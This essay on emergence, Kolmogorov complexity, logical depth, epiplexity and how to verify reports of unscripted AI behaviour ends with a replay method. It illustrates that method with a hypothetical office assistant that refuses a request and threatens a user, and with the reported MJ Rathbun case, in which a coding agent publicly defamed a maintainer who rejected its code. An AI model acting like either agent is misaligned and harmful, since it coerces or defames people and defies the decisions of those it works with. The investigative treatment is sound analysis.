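Michel could predict something that a newcomer with the same table could not, which suggests that emergence depends on the observer. Bedau disagreed, arguing that the need to simulate isn't due to human limitations. Even an imaginary calculator of unlimited power would still have to simulate, though it would do so faster than people.

Abrahão and Zenil disagree, and their definition puts the observer in from the start. They model an observer as a computer that holds a theory (a finite set of axioms) and some information from watching the system. Their measure is conditional Kolmogorov complexity, written K(x | y), which is the length of the shortest program that prints x when someone supplies y. Simplified a little, a system's behaviour is emergent for an observer when

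K(behaviour | everything the observer has) > c₁ + c₂ + c₃

The three constants are allowances for the choice of measure, errors in observation and the processing of what the observer knows. The behaviour is emergent if the observer would still need substantial extra information to compute it. The same behaviour is not emergent for an observer whose axioms include that information. Abrahão and Zenil conclude that Bedau's claim holds only if all observers have the same theory and allowances.

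Bedau can reasonably reply that the second observer may already have the answer, which somebody had to get from somewhere. If it came from a simulation, looking it up is no evidence that anyone could have avoided simulating. Michel's knowledge is different because it is a method that removes the need to simulate. Whether such a method exists is a fact about the system, regardless of who knows the method.

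The definition also doesn't capture what makes the busy beaver hard. The ten entries contain all the information needed to compute the number of steps, so K(number of steps | table) is tiny. A newcomer lacks time or a good idea rather than information. Abrahão and Zenil do discuss limited computing time, with an example in which only one of two fast observers can solve a problem, because it has a short certificate that the other lacks. That version is closer to how a program's output surprises people.

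They also describe a type of emergence in which every observer, however well informed, reaches a time after which the system's behaviour exceeds what the observer's theory can supply. Their evolutionary example is a sequence of programs produced by successive random mutations, in which the complexity of the output after t mutations is expected to be at least on the order of the cube root of t. The mutations keep adding new information from outside. A closed program receives none, so anyone with its code and starting state can regenerate the entire run from a short description, given the number of steps.

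According to the paper, whether this permanent kind of emergence is "strong" depends on what "in principle" means. No ordinary computer with a finite theory can keep up, but an imaginary machine with an infinite store of the right information could. The paper does not choose a label.

### The Lovelace Test

Some philosophers and engineers have turned the difficulty of explaining an output into a test of creativity. Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci (2001), in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test*, complained that Turing's test, in which a machine has to pass for human in conversation, encourages programmers to build tricks. They wanted a test based on the relation between a system, its output and its designer. Robert Marks, an electrical engineer who defends the test, gives its formal version in a book excerpt. As Marks, in *Machines with Minds?*, states it, an artificial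 agent A, designed by H, passes if and only if:

1. A produces an output o.
2. A produced o through processes it can repeat, and not through a fluke hardware error.
3. H cannot explain how A produced o, and neither can someone with H's knowledge and resources.

Condition 1 only identifies the output in question, and condition 2 excludes accidents. Condition 3 requires more than surprise, since a surprised programmer can often look back and work out what happened. Marks notes that this distinguishes it from the surprises Turing described.

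Marks holds that no AI has passed. One of his examples comes from his own work for the US Office of Naval Research, in which simulated predators called bullies hunted prey called dweebs in a closed room. An evolutionary search went through thousands of possible rules for the dweebs to find those that kept the last one alive longest. In the winning strategy, a single dweeb led all the bullies round in circles while the rest huddled in a corner. When the bullies caught it, the others scattered, and another dweeb took over the role. Nobody had written self-sacrifice into the code, and Marks had not expected it. He still fails the program because it found what it was written to search for, a long-lived swarm. He treats AlphaGo's famous move the same way, since its makers trained it to play Go.

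According to Marks, only something "outside of what code was programmed to do" would pass, such as dweebs killing bullies when the code gave them no way to kill. This test differs from condition 3, because a designer may fail to explain an output that the code allows. No output can be outside what the code and its inputs allow, so Marks's version guarantees the verdict "no system has passed" before anyone looks at a system.

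The obvious objection to condition 3 is that it measures the designers' ignorance. Neural networks are black boxes, so their developers already cannot explain how they produce their outputs. Selmer Bringsjord, the first of the test's three inventors, raised this objection in an interview with Marks, transcribed in Mind Matters' *Thinking Machines?* (2020). He answered that the functions these systems learn are simple and known. Perfect play in Go has an exact definition, and keeping a car in its lane nearly does. People can know the function without knowing how a network came to approximate it.

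That answer works for Go but not for language models, because nobody has an exact definition of a good short story or a useful reply. Bringsjord said a novel of the right sort would impress him, provided someone had checked that the machine held no stored novel or passages. The functions he called simple are not the relevant ones for a system that writes prose.

Condition 3 itself contains the best reply to the objection. It covers anyone with the designer's knowledge and resources, so a system doesn't count as creative just because its designer is lazy or forgetful. The system passes only if a competent attempt to explain its output fails. This makes the test more defensible, but the result still depends on what people know at the time. Thompson could not determine how some cells in his circuit affected the others, so the circuit arguably passed in 1996. If someone later works out the coupling,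 the unchanged circuit will fail.

The test also sets no standard for how detailed an explanation must be. "Training adjusted the weights to predict text, and the weights produced this sentence" is a true account of anything a language model writes, and if that is enough, no language model can pass. If the designer has to say what each group of weights contributed, nearly every sentence passes, including "Paris is the capital of France." According to R&D World, the computer scientist Mark Riedl complained that the original test has no clear or measurable parameters. In his replacement, Lovelace 2.0, a human evaluator sets constraints that the system's work must satisfy. This makes the result easier to score, but the test no longer measures whether anyone can explain the output.

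*The Challenge of Proving Creativity in AI* (Mind Matters, 2025) reports two objections to the Lovelace Test from Georgios Mappouras, who has proposed a different test of machine intelligence. The first is that a designer who builds a system to be creative should not be shocked when it works. This objection misses condition 3, because a designer can fully expect a good result and still be unable to explain it. The second is that ruling out a hidden source for an output would mean checking everything the system learned from. This is a practical problem for any claim of novelty, whether or not it relies on the Lovelace Test.

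### "Emergent abilities" of language models

Researchers who study language models use "emergent" in a separate sense. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller ones would not predict it. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-3 models scored close to zero on short arithmetic problems until they reached 13 billion weights, when scores jumped.

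Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the jumps come from the scoring. Suppose an answer has ten symbols and earns credit only if all ten are right. If a model gets each symbol right with probability p, independently of the others, its expected score is p¹⁰.

| Chance of getting one symbol right | Chance of getting all ten right |
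|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.001 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 |

The values in the left-hand column can rise steadily as models grow, while those in the right-hand column stay near zero and then rise sharply. Schaeffer and his co-authors found that over 92% of the reported emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under just two all-or-nothing measures. They also made abilities seem to appear suddenly in image-recognition networks by choosing a harsh enough measure. Kim mentions a similar view, that emerging abilities depend on the benchmarks used.

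The critique explains many of the curves, but the jumps still matter. An almost correct sum is still wrong, so a model doesn't help someone who needs the right answer until it gets every digit correct. The critique also doesn't explain every jump. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues (2024) plotted test scores against how well each model predicted text. On some tasks, scores stayed at chance until prediction passed a certain quality, even under smooth measures.

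By 2025 the dispute had partly moved from scoring to training. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Rosie Zhao and colleagues trained the same small networks many times with different random seeds. On some tasks the runs split into two distinct groups, those that had learned the task and those that had not. Larger networks learned the task more often. A researcher who trains only one network at each size can therefore see a sudden jump in performance even though the probability of success rises smoothly with size.

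In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell (2025) argue that a jump in a score is not enough for emergence as complexity scientists use the word. Researchers would also need to find that the network had organised itself so that a simpler, higher-level description captures what it does, as "a glider moving diagonally" does for five cells on Conway's board. When jumps occur and what counts as emergence are both still open questions. Neither concerns whether a model went beyond its code, because the small model and the large one can run the same source code with different numbers of weights. A jump also doesn't show where an ability came from, which was the issue when Google's managers said in 2023 that a model had picked up Bengali unprompted.

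## What counts as new in a formal system

It is hard to say what someone adds by discovering a consequence of a set of rules, even if finding it took years, because the rules already determined it. Mathematics is the clearest example. A formal system consists of axioms, which are statements accepted without proof, and rules for deriving further statements from them. *Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) restates the definition of proof that the German mathematician David Hilbert gave about a hundred years ago. A proof is a list of statements, each of which is either an axiom or a statement B that follows from two earlier entries, A and "A implies B". A theorem is the last statement in such a list. The axioms and rules therefore determine which statements are theorems, including those that nobody will ever prove, just as a program and its input determine the output.

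By the strict measure of information theory, a theorem or an output adds almost nothing to what it follows from. But this measure ignores the computation needed to derive it. In theories that count that computation, a theorem or an output can give new information to someone who already had everything it follows from.

### The shortest description of an output

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and then stops. A string of a million zeros has low complexity, because a one-line program prints it. A record of a million coin tosses almost always has complexity near a million, because no program that prints it is much shorter than the record itself. Most strings have no short program because there are too few short programs to go around. For example, there are 2^1000 strings of 1,000 bits but fewer than 2^990 programs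 shorter than 990 bits, so fewer than one string in a thousand has a program that short.

The value of K(x) depends on the programming language, but only up to a constant. Putting an interpreter in front of a program lets it run in another language, so changing languages adds at most the length of the interpreter. Abrahão and Zenil used conditional complexity, K(x | y), to define emergence. It is the length of the shortest program that outputs x when given y.

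Now suppose that a program p turns an input x into an output y. Someone can always describe y by writing down p and x, preceded by a fixed routine that runs one on the other. If the routine is c bits long, and p and x are written so that each marks its own end, this description has |p| + |x| + c bits. The shortest description of y cannot be longer than that, so

K(y) ≤ |p| + |x| + c

The bound does not depend on running time, so the 46 bits of the five-state busy beaver's table are enough to specify its whole run. If someone stops an endless program after t steps and keeps what it has printed, then t counts as input too. If t is a million, it adds only about 20 bits, plus a few to mark where the number ends.

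For an observer who already has p and x, the bound tightens to K(y | p, x) ≤ c, because the observer lacks only the instruction to run the program. By this measure, no output is new to someone who has the whole starting state and the later input, and no theorem is new to someone who has the axioms and knows where to look in a systematic list of proofs.

### Facts about the world

The data processing inequality sets a similar limit on what a calculation can reveal about an uncertain fact. The mutual information I(X; W) is the number of bits by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about W. If someone computes Y from X alone, with or without random choices unrelated to W, then

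I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W)

Suppose W is the result of a fair coin toss, and X is a report of the toss that is right nine times in ten. The report gives about 0.53 bits of information about the toss. Calculating with the report cannot raise that figure, but a second witness could.

The inequality matters when a system claims to have discovered a fact about the world. If the surviving records of a voyage leave the ship's cargo undetermined, a language model that has read them all cannot work out the cargo by reasoning for longer. It would need later input, such as from an archive or an instrument. But the inequality does not help with theorems, because whether a mathematical statement follows from the axioms is not a matter of chance. Its entropy (Shannon's measure of uncertainty) is therefore zero both before and after anybody proves it.

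### The program that prints every proof

This four-line program prints every string of 0s and 1s, shortest first:

```
n = 2
while True:
    print(bin(n)[3:])
    n = n + 1
```

A short program can list every finite string of bits by counting up from 2, writing each number in binary and dropping the leading 1. This gives 0, 1, 00, 01, 10, 11, 000 and so on. Every proof that fits into 1,000 bits is on the list, including proofs of theorems that nobody has thought of. A thousand bits hold only 125 characters of ordinary text, but the list also contains every longer proof.

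A program that counts up from n = 1 and prints each n in binary without its leading 1 will eventually print every proof, but nobody would credit it with the proofs. To point to a particular 1,000-bit proof, someone has to give the value of n at which the program prints it. In binary, that value is the proof with a 1 in front, so it is one bit longer than the proof, and all the information lies in the selection of n. A repetitive proof may have a shorter description, but that is due to the repetition, not the program.

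A proof checker can make the selection automatically. It is a program that tests whether a string is a valid proof of a given statement, and it can be fairly short. A program that runs the list through a checker will print a valid proof of the statement if there is one. The complexity of that proof is then at most the combined length of the statement, the checker and the four lines that generate the list, plus a constant, however long the proof is. But the search is too slow to find long proofs in practice. The list reaches the 1,000-bit strings after about 10^301 entries, and a machine that printed a billion billion entries a second would need about 10^283 seconds to reach them.

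Practical systems that generate and filter start with a generator that is better than random typing. Suppose a language model gives a certain 1,000-bit proof a probability of one in a million, or about 2^-20, while random typing gives it 2^-1000. Finding the proof then takes about a million samples, so the filter contributes about 20 bits of the selection. The other 980 bits come from the model's weights and the prompt, which were in place before the filtering began. Anyone with full access to a model can calculate this split, because the model computes a probability for each piece of text it might write next.

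Filtering a program's output also adds information that the program did not have. If a person reads a thousand love letters from Strachey's program and publishes the best one, that choice supplies about 10 bits. A user who keeps one answer out of 64 supplies 6. A laboratory test that rejects most of the molecules a program proposes supplies information too, since its results are later input from the world. Publishing only the selected output credits the program with these choices.

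### The scandal of deduction

Philosophers ran into the same difficulty in logic. On a standard account, the information in a statement consists of the possibilities it excludes. "It rained on Monday", for example, excludes a dry Monday. The conclusion of a valid deduction excludes nothing that the premises don't, so even a thousand-page proof adds no information to its premises. The Finnish philosopher Jaakko Hintikka called this the scandal of deduction. In *Surface Information and Depth Information*, he found it strange that philosophers of knowledge and language had neglected the notion of information, and he tried to apply it to logic.

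The underlying problem, according to Hintikka in *Complexity of information extraction in logical semantics*, is that a statement does not always show directly which alternatives it excludes. Some possibilities are only apparent, and ruling them out takes inference. A measure of surface information still counts them, while a measure of depth information does not.

No village can have a barber, himself a villager, who shaves exactly those villagers who do not shave themselves. If he shaves himself, he is someone he must not shave, and if he doesn't, he is someone he must shave. "There is no such village" therefore has no depth information, because it excludes only something impossible. It does have surface information for a reader who had counted the village as possible. Deduction never adds depth information, but it can add surface information by showing that something that seemed possible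 is not.

This matches the experience of learning something from a proof. It also explains why we cannot skip that experience. In the logic of "every" and "some", no program can always tell merely apparent possibilities from real ones, so there is no general method for calculating depth information.

But the distinction is too narrow to measure how much a deduction yields. Hintikka's technique exposes hidden impossibilities by adding individuals to the description, as when one asks whether the barber shaves himself. Deductions that use only "and", "or" and "not" add no individuals, so surface and depth information coincide and the yield is zero again. Yet such deductions can be very hard. A hundred yes-or-no statements allow about 10^30 combinations, and no known method is fast in every case. Logicians have since tried grading these deductions by how deeply they nest assumptions made only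 for the sake of argument. A computer can quickly check an inference without such assumptions, and the computation required grows as the nesting gets deeper.

### Logical depth

The IBM physicist Charles Bennett proposed measuring the work itself. In *Complexity in the Universe*, he describes organised states as "implausible save as the result of a long causal history". Examples include a living cell and a book of logarithms.

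Bennett's measure, logical depth, is roughly how long the shortest program for an object takes to run. A deep object has a short program that takes a long time to run. A string of zeros is shallow because its short program finishes almost at once. A record of coin tosses is also shallow because its shortest program just prints a stored copy. In this respect, according to a Complexity Explorer lecture, logical depth is closer to intuition than Kolmogorov complexity, which is highest for random strings.

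The exact definition of depth has to allow for programs that are slightly longer than the shortest but much faster. In *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?*, Bennett (2012) calls an object d-deep with s bits of significance if every program that computes it in fewer than d steps is compressible by at least s bits. A program is compressible by s bits if a description s bits shorter would produce it. Anyone who claims that a deep object arose quickly must therefore accept s bits of unexplained coincidence, which for s = 20 is as unlikely as 20 coin tosses all landing heads.

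Depth follows what Bennett calls a slow growth law. A fast deterministic process cannot turn a shallow object into a deep one, and a fast random process can do so only with low probability. In Bennett's example, a single bacterium dropped into a flask of sterile nutrient greatly increases the flask's organised complexity. The billions of bacteria that grow from it add little more, because copying is quick and does not create depth.

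By the law, getting a deep output from a shallow starting state takes a long computation. If a deep output appears after a few seconds, the starting state or the later input was almost certainly deep already. When a language model prints a difficult proof in seconds, most of the proof's depth may well come from the model's weights, which were produced by a long training run on texts that took people centuries to write.

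The law is hard to apply because depth is hard to measure. Bennett notes that proving a deep object deep takes exponential effort, and that a shallow object cannot be proved shallow at all. Depth can also be very sensitive to the length of program allowed. *On the Logical Depth Function and the Running Time of Shortest Programs* (2013) describes an infinite series of strings for which allowing one more bit of program cuts the running time by an amount that grows faster than any computable function. Depth also does not measure interest or usefulness, so a useless number that takes a year to compute may be deeper than a good idea.

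### What an observer with limited time can learn

Logical depth measures how long an object takes to make. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure of how much an observer with limited computing time can learn from data. One of its motivating examples is AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without human games. The rules of chess fit into a few hundred bytes and the learning algorithm is short, yet the trained network has tens of millions of weights and plays better than any person. By the Kolmogorov bound, the weights contain no more information than the rules, the algorithm and the random choices during training combined.

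Training language models raises a similar puzzle. Developers often train one model on text that another model wrote, and this can help, even though the strict measures seem to imply that the text adds nothing to what the model that wrote it already contained.

Finzi and colleagues consider programs that model a source of data X. Each program P must be able to compute the probability of any possible string and to draw samples, and it must do both within a time limit T. The total cost of using P is

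|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

Here |P| is the length of the program in bits, and E stands for the average over the data. The other term is the average number of bits needed to record the data with the program's help. For example, an outcome to which P gives a probability of 1/8 takes 3 bits. Let P* be the program with the lowest total cost. Then

- the epiplexity of the data is S_T(X) = |P*|
- the time-bounded entropy of the data is H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)]

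Epiplexity, short for epistemic complexity, is the amount of structure worth building into a model. Time-bounded entropy is what remains unpredictable with the best model that runs within the time limit. Coin tosses have almost no epiplexity, because a very short program ("every string is equally likely") models them as well as anything can, but their time-bounded entropy is as high as possible. A source that prints either 010101… or 101010… has little of either. A large archive of chess games has some structure to learn and much that nobody can predict.

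### How a calculation can create information

With these definitions, a deterministic calculation can increase the information in its input. The clearest case is a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short random seed into a long string that no fast program can tell apart from coin tosses. Let the seed have k bits and the output n bits. The Kolmogorov complexity of the output is at most about k plus the length of the generator. But Finzi and colleagues prove that for an observer limited to polynomial time (a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of n), the time-bounded entropy of the output exceeds that of the seed by more than

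n − k − nε − c

where ε is a tiny allowance for how well a fast program can tell the output from real coin tosses, and c is a constant. With a seed of 256 bits and an output of a million bits, nearly the whole million would count as new. The proof assumes that pseudorandom generators exist, which mathematicians have not proved but which cryptography takes for granted.

All of this new information is noise. The epiplexity of the generator's output is at most c + nε, so an audience can learn almost nothing from the output, even when they cannot predict any of it. Turing's small program on the Manchester computer, whose answers he defied anyone to predict, was probably of this kind.

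Less has been proved about learnable structure. Finzi and colleagues prove that epiplexity can grow without limit as the data get longer, again under a cryptographic assumption. But they guarantee only logarithmic growth, far less than the structure networks seem to extract from real text, and their proof does not produce an example. The evidence for large amounts of structure comes from experiments.

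### Reading structure off a loss curve

Nobody can search through all programs for the best one, so the researchers trained neural networks of many sizes and estimated how much information each network had absorbed. The simpler of their two methods uses the loss curve, which shows how many bits per symbol a network needs to record new data at each stage of training. The estimate is the area between this curve and the final loss:

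epiplexity ≈ sum over training steps of (loss at that step − final loss)

Suppose a network trains on four blocks of 1,000 symbols, its average loss on them is 5, 4, 3 and 2 bits per symbol, and its final loss is 2. The area between the loss curve and the final loss is then 3,000 + 2,000 + 1,000 + 0, or 6,000 bits. With coin tosses the loss never falls, so the area is zero. With a trivial pattern the loss might drop from 5 to 0 within 20 symbols, which gives at most 100 bits. The area is large only for data on which the loss keeps falling as training continues.

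Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that this shortcut is not rigorous. It subtracts one upper bound from another, and it doesn't guarantee that anyone could rebuild the network within the time allowed. Their more careful method trains a second network, the student, on text sampled from the first, the teacher. At each step it counts the bits needed to steer the student towards the teacher's predictions, and the total is the length of an actual recipe for rebuilding the student. This method is typically 2 to 10 times slower than the shortcut. The shortcut's loss-curve estimate is usually several times larger, but the two methods mostly rank datasets in the same order.

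For each computing budget, the researchers then look for the network size and amount of training that give the shortest total description. They concede that their figures depend on the type of network and how well they tuned it, but they do not expect either factor to reverse any large difference.

### Three rules and a row of cells

The main demonstration uses elementary cellular automata, one-dimensional relatives of the Game of Life. Each cell in a row is 0 or 1, and its next state depends on its current state and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible patterns, so eight bits specify a rule, and there are 256 rules.

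Finzi and colleagues took rows of 64 cells, ran a rule for 48 steps, and trained networks to predict the last row from the first. They estimated epiplexity and time-bounded entropy for 100 million symbols of output.

| Rule | Its eight bits | Course of training | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 00001111 | Loss falls quickly, then levels off | Low | Low |
| 30 | 00011110 | No progress | As high as possible | Almost none |
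| 54 | 00110110 | Loss keeps falling slowly | Medium | High |

Rule 15 gives each cell the opposite of its left neighbour's state, so on a row closed into a ring, 48 steps move the whole pattern 48 places to the right. A network learns this quickly. Rule 30 scrambles the row so thoroughly that the networks learned nothing from it. Rule 54 produces moving patterns that collide, similar to gliders, and the networks kept finding regularities as training continued. Rules 30 and 54 differ in only two of their eight bits and take the same amount of computation to run, so a program's length and running time don't indicate how much there is to learn from its output.

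The researchers also tested what happens when the observer has more computing time. They ran rule 54 for 64 steps and compared networks that predicted the final row directly with networks that also wrote out intermediate rows. Writing out 2, 4 or 8 rows, including the final one, brought no advantage. With 16 rows, one for every four steps, the result depended on the compute budget. At low budgets the direct networks did better, and their epiplexity rose with more computation. Above a certain budget the step-by-step networks did better, and both the total description length and the epiplexity dropped abruptly.

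The step-by-step networks had probably learned to simulate the rule. A simulation has a very short description but needs many operations. A network that cannot perform that many has to learn a longer list of shortcuts, such as which patterns travel and what happens when they meet. Finzi and colleagues infer this from the curves, rather than from representations of gliders found inside the networks. They also expect such drops to be rare in practice, because natural data seldom have a simple generating rule that anyone has enough computing power to run.

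A short program could play perfect chess by examining every line of play to the end, but no computer could finish the search. The millions of weights in AlphaZero's neural network partly substitute for that search.

Finzi and colleagues turn this into a definition of emergence. A process is emergent if two observers, one with much less computing time than the other, need about equally large models to predict one step, but the difference in size between the models they need for many steps grows without limit as the system gets larger. This definition depends on the observer's resources, just as Abrahão and Zenil's depends on the observer's theory. Finzi and colleagues have not proved that the Game of Life meets it.

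### A method that the generator does not contain

Another of their experiments comes closer to the everyday claim about unscripted procedures. It used a Markov chain, which picks each symbol at random with probabilities that depend on the previous symbol. The researchers' program generated a table of these probabilities for eight symbols, printed only part of it, and then printed a sequence of 512 symbols drawn using the full table. A network had to predict the sequence.

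To do that well, the network must use the printed probabilities where it has them and estimate the missing ones by tracking what has followed each symbol so far. The generating program does not estimate them because it has the full table. Yet the trained networks reached a loss achievable only by combining both methods. Measured epiplexity was highest when only part of the table was printed. It was lower when all or none of the table was printed, because one method is then enough.

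So a network can learn a method never used by the program that generated its data. Finzi and colleagues recount that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has made the same point about detective stories. The author picks the murderer and then plants the clues, while a reader who wants to predict the murderer's name has to work back from them.

Epiplexity also has some connection with usefulness. Finzi and colleagues trained networks on the same chess games in two formats, one with the moves first and the other with the final position first. The position-first version was harder to predict and had more epiplexity, presumably because the network had to work out how the position could have arisen. After further training on 50,000 examples, the network trained on that version was considerably better at judging which side had the better position, but no better at chess puzzles. The researchers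 stress that high epiplexity does not guarantee success at any particular task.

These results support the claim that an observer with limited time can learn structure from a program's output that is not apparent in the short program itself. They do not show that any program exceeded its rules, since eight bits and a starting row still determine every later row of cells, and the Kolmogorov bound still holds. When Finzi and colleagues write that computation creates information, they mean information as they define it, which they explicitly distinguish from Shannon's and Kolmogorov's kinds.

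A more serious limitation for someone judging a single output is that epiplexity is a property of a source of data, such as a million games, and not of one proof or one recipe. The obvious time-limited version for individual strings fails because, as Finzi and colleagues show, a small interpreter with a built-in time limit would serve as the "model" for every string, so every string would have the same trivial amount of structure. Nobody can therefore compute the epiplexity of a procedure that a chatbot printed. We can still ask how much work separates that procedure from the starting state.

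### New theorems, definitions and axioms

A program can eventually print every theorem of a fixed formal system by listing all possible proofs in order of length, checking each one and printing the last line of those that pass. So a theorem can be new only relative to what people had proved before, or to what they could have worked out in the time they had.

Definitions and lemmas (theorems that serve as steps in other proofs) do not make anything new provable, but they can make expressions and proofs much shorter. Anyone can replace a defined name with what it stands for, and can write out a lemma's proof again wherever the lemma is used. For example, define a₁ as x·x, a₂ as a₁·a₁, and so on up to a₂₀. These twenty short lines name a product of 1,048,576 x's. Or suppose that in a chain of 30 lemmas, each after the first uses the one before it twice. Without lemmas, a proof of the last would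 have to repeat the proof of the first more than 500 million times.

A fixed system can also produce new lemmas. A program can look for passages that recur in its proofs, name them, and keep the names that make the whole collection shorter. A good lemma is arguably a greater novelty than most theorems, because it makes many other results easier to prove. Bennett has a related idea for objects in general, calling an object wise if it is deep and if having it makes a large and interesting family of other deep objects shallow.

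New axioms are different because a formal system cannot derive an axiom that is independent of those it has, meaning that neither the axiom nor its denial follows from them. For example, without the parallel postulate, Euclid's postulates do not settle whether a line has exactly one parallel through a given point outside it. Geometers can add a postulate that there is exactly one or that there are many, and the two choices lead to different geometries.

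Gregory Chaitin proved that for any consistent formal system there is a number L such that the system cannot prove K(x) > L for any particular string x, although nearly all long strings have a complexity far above L. If it could, a program could search the system's proofs until it found one ending in "K(x) > L", then print that x. The program would need to contain only the axioms, the number L and a short search routine, so for a large enough L it would be shorter than L bits. The string it printed would then have a complexity below L, contradicting the proof. According to Finzi and colleagues, L is often no more than a few thousand.

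Coin tosses are enough to get past this limit. If someone tosses a coin ten million times, records the results as a string s, and adds the axiom "K(s) > 1,000,000" to the system, the axiom is almost certainly true, and the old system could not have proved it. However, the new information came from the coin, and the reason for believing the axiom is an argument about probability that the old system does not contain.

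A program can also print new axioms without flipping a coin. Kurt Gödel proved that a consistent formal system cannot prove its own consistency if it contains enough arithmetic and a program can list its axioms. So a program can start from such a system, add the axiom "this system is consistent", add a similar axiom about the enlarged system, and so on indefinitely. Each enlarged system proves things that the one before it could not. But the program that adds the axioms stays the same, and everything it will ever prove follows from its code. The added axioms are all true if the original system is sound, but the program has no proof that it is, so anyone who trusts that system needs other grounds.

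## Checking a report of unscripted behaviour

Reports that a system did something nobody told it to do usually begin with a screenshot or a short transcript. These leave out most of the starting state, so readers see a striking output beside an ordinary question and assume the system came up with the rest on its own. An investigator can check such a report by getting the full record, rerunning the system from the same starting state, removing inputs one at a time and counting how often the behaviour recurs.

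### Record, replay and removal

The record should cover the whole starting state and everything the model received later, including earlier turns of the conversation and tool outputs. It also needs to give the exact model version and the temperature, a setting that controls how often the model picks less likely words.

To replay the record, the investigator gives the same model the same material up to the moment before the behaviour. Tool results should also come from the record, because a web page may have changed since. An exact repeat is often impossible, because even the order in which the processors add numbers can change the output. The investigator therefore replays the record many times and measures how often the behaviour recurs.

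Suppose an office assistant refused a request and threatened to complain to the user's manager, and an investigator then replayed the record 200 times under each of four conditions.

| Condition | Replays with a threat, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Full record | 60 |
| Memory file removed | 57 |
| Web search removed | 63 |
| "Never back down" replaced with a neutral instruction | 2 |

Chance alone moves a count of 60 by six or seven either way, so the memory file and the web search made no visible difference. The instruction clearly did, but the threat also depended on the model's weights, which had to supply the idea of complaining to a manager.

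Removing one input at a time can miss a cause that appears twice. If the memory file also contained "never back down", removing either copy might leave the rate near 60, and only removing both would lower it. It therefore helps to also start with the bare question and add inputs back. If the threats continue with only the question, they come from the weights, and the investigator has to look for their cause in training.

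### One transcript from a million runs

A behaviour with a probability of 1 in 10,000 appears about 100 times in a million runs. The chance that it never appears is less than 1 in 10^43. People share the conversations that amaze them and forget the others, so a behaviour this rare can easily become famous.

One striking transcript is weak evidence of what a system tends to do or how its makers designed it. If one system makes threats in one run out of ten and another in one run out of 10,000, both are practically certain to produce at least one threat over a million runs. A transcript picked from those runs because it contains a threat therefore doesn't help distinguish the two systems. A threat in a single run chosen in advance would, because it is 1,000 times as likely to come from the first system as from the second. Anyone judging a transcript needs to know how many runs there were and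 how someone picked this one.

Readers also don't decide beforehand what would count as striking. If a thousand behaviours would each amaze them, and each occurs once in a million runs, a million runs will produce about a thousand amazing transcripts.

Rare behaviour is also hard to reproduce. If 300 replays never show it, its rate under those conditions is probably below 1%. But a behaviour with a probability of 1 in 10,000 would be absent from 300 replays 97% of the time, so failing to reproduce it doesn't show that someone faked the transcript. Having a 95% chance of seeing it at least once would take about 30,000 replays. Someone deploying a system still has to care about behaviour this rare, because a million runs could include about 100 threats, and the harmless runs don't make those threats less serious.

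### The MJ Rathbun case

In February 2026 a coding agent published an attack on a programmer who had declined its work. The programmer, Scott Shambaugh, is a volunteer maintainer of Matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. On 10 February an account named crabby-rathbun submitted a pull request, which is a proposed code change for maintainers to review. The request made a small change to three files, with benchmarks showing a 36% speedup, according to Longterm Wiki. Matplotlib had reserved that task for human newcomers. The account's website identified its owner, "MJ Rathbun", as an agent running on OpenClaw, software that lets a language model act on a computer and the internet with little supervision. Shambaugh closed the request.

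A post of about 1,100 words then appeared on the agent's blog, accusing Shambaugh of prejudice, hypocrisy and "gatekeeping". The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* dates it to 11 February. The post used his coding history, personal information from the web and details that he says were made up. In The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, he wrote that an agent whose owner was unknown had "autonomously" written and published it. The Register's *AI bot seemingly shames developer for rejected pull request* (2026) noted that the agent's creator might instead have written the post or prompted a model to write it.

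Ars Technica, a technology news site, soon added an error to the public record by running a story with quotations attributed to Shambaugh that he had never written. The site later admitted that the quotations came from an AI tool, as he recounts on The Shamblog. An investigator should therefore work from the original posts and logs.

According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, the operator came forward anonymously in mid-February and called the project a "social experiment". The Shamblog reproduces the operator's statement and the agent's SOUL.md, a file that sets an OpenClaw agent's personality. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. The disclosed instructions explain much, but not all, of the agent's behaviour.

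| What the agent did | Disclosed instruction |
|---|---|
| Found a task in Matplotlib and submitted code | Find and fix bugs in scientific open-source projects and open pull requests |
| Answered the maintainers without checking first | "you respond, dont ask me", the operator's usual reply |
| Wrote about the dispute in public | Blog frequently and document its activity on GitHub, the site that hosts the code |
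| Refused to accept the decision | "Don't stand down" and "Push back when necessary" |
| Looked up background material | "Be resourceful" and search before asking |
| Attacked Shambaugh's character, using personal and invented details | None |

The occasion, the outlet and much of the tone came from the instructions. They did not call for a personal attack, and SOUL.md arguably prohibited one, since its "only real rule" was not to be "an asshole" or leak private information. The choice of target and the accusations probably came mostly from the weights, because the internet text used to train models includes many angry posts about project maintainers. In *Are you ready for AI to defame you online* (2026), on the website of the radio station WTOP, Shambaugh later said that the AI seemed to take its instructions to mean it should "go through a person who gets in your way".

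A table like this is weaker evidence than removing inputs, because you can easily find a suitable instruction once you know what happened. SOUL.md also contains the instruction "Brevity is mandatory", but the agent wrote 1,100 words.

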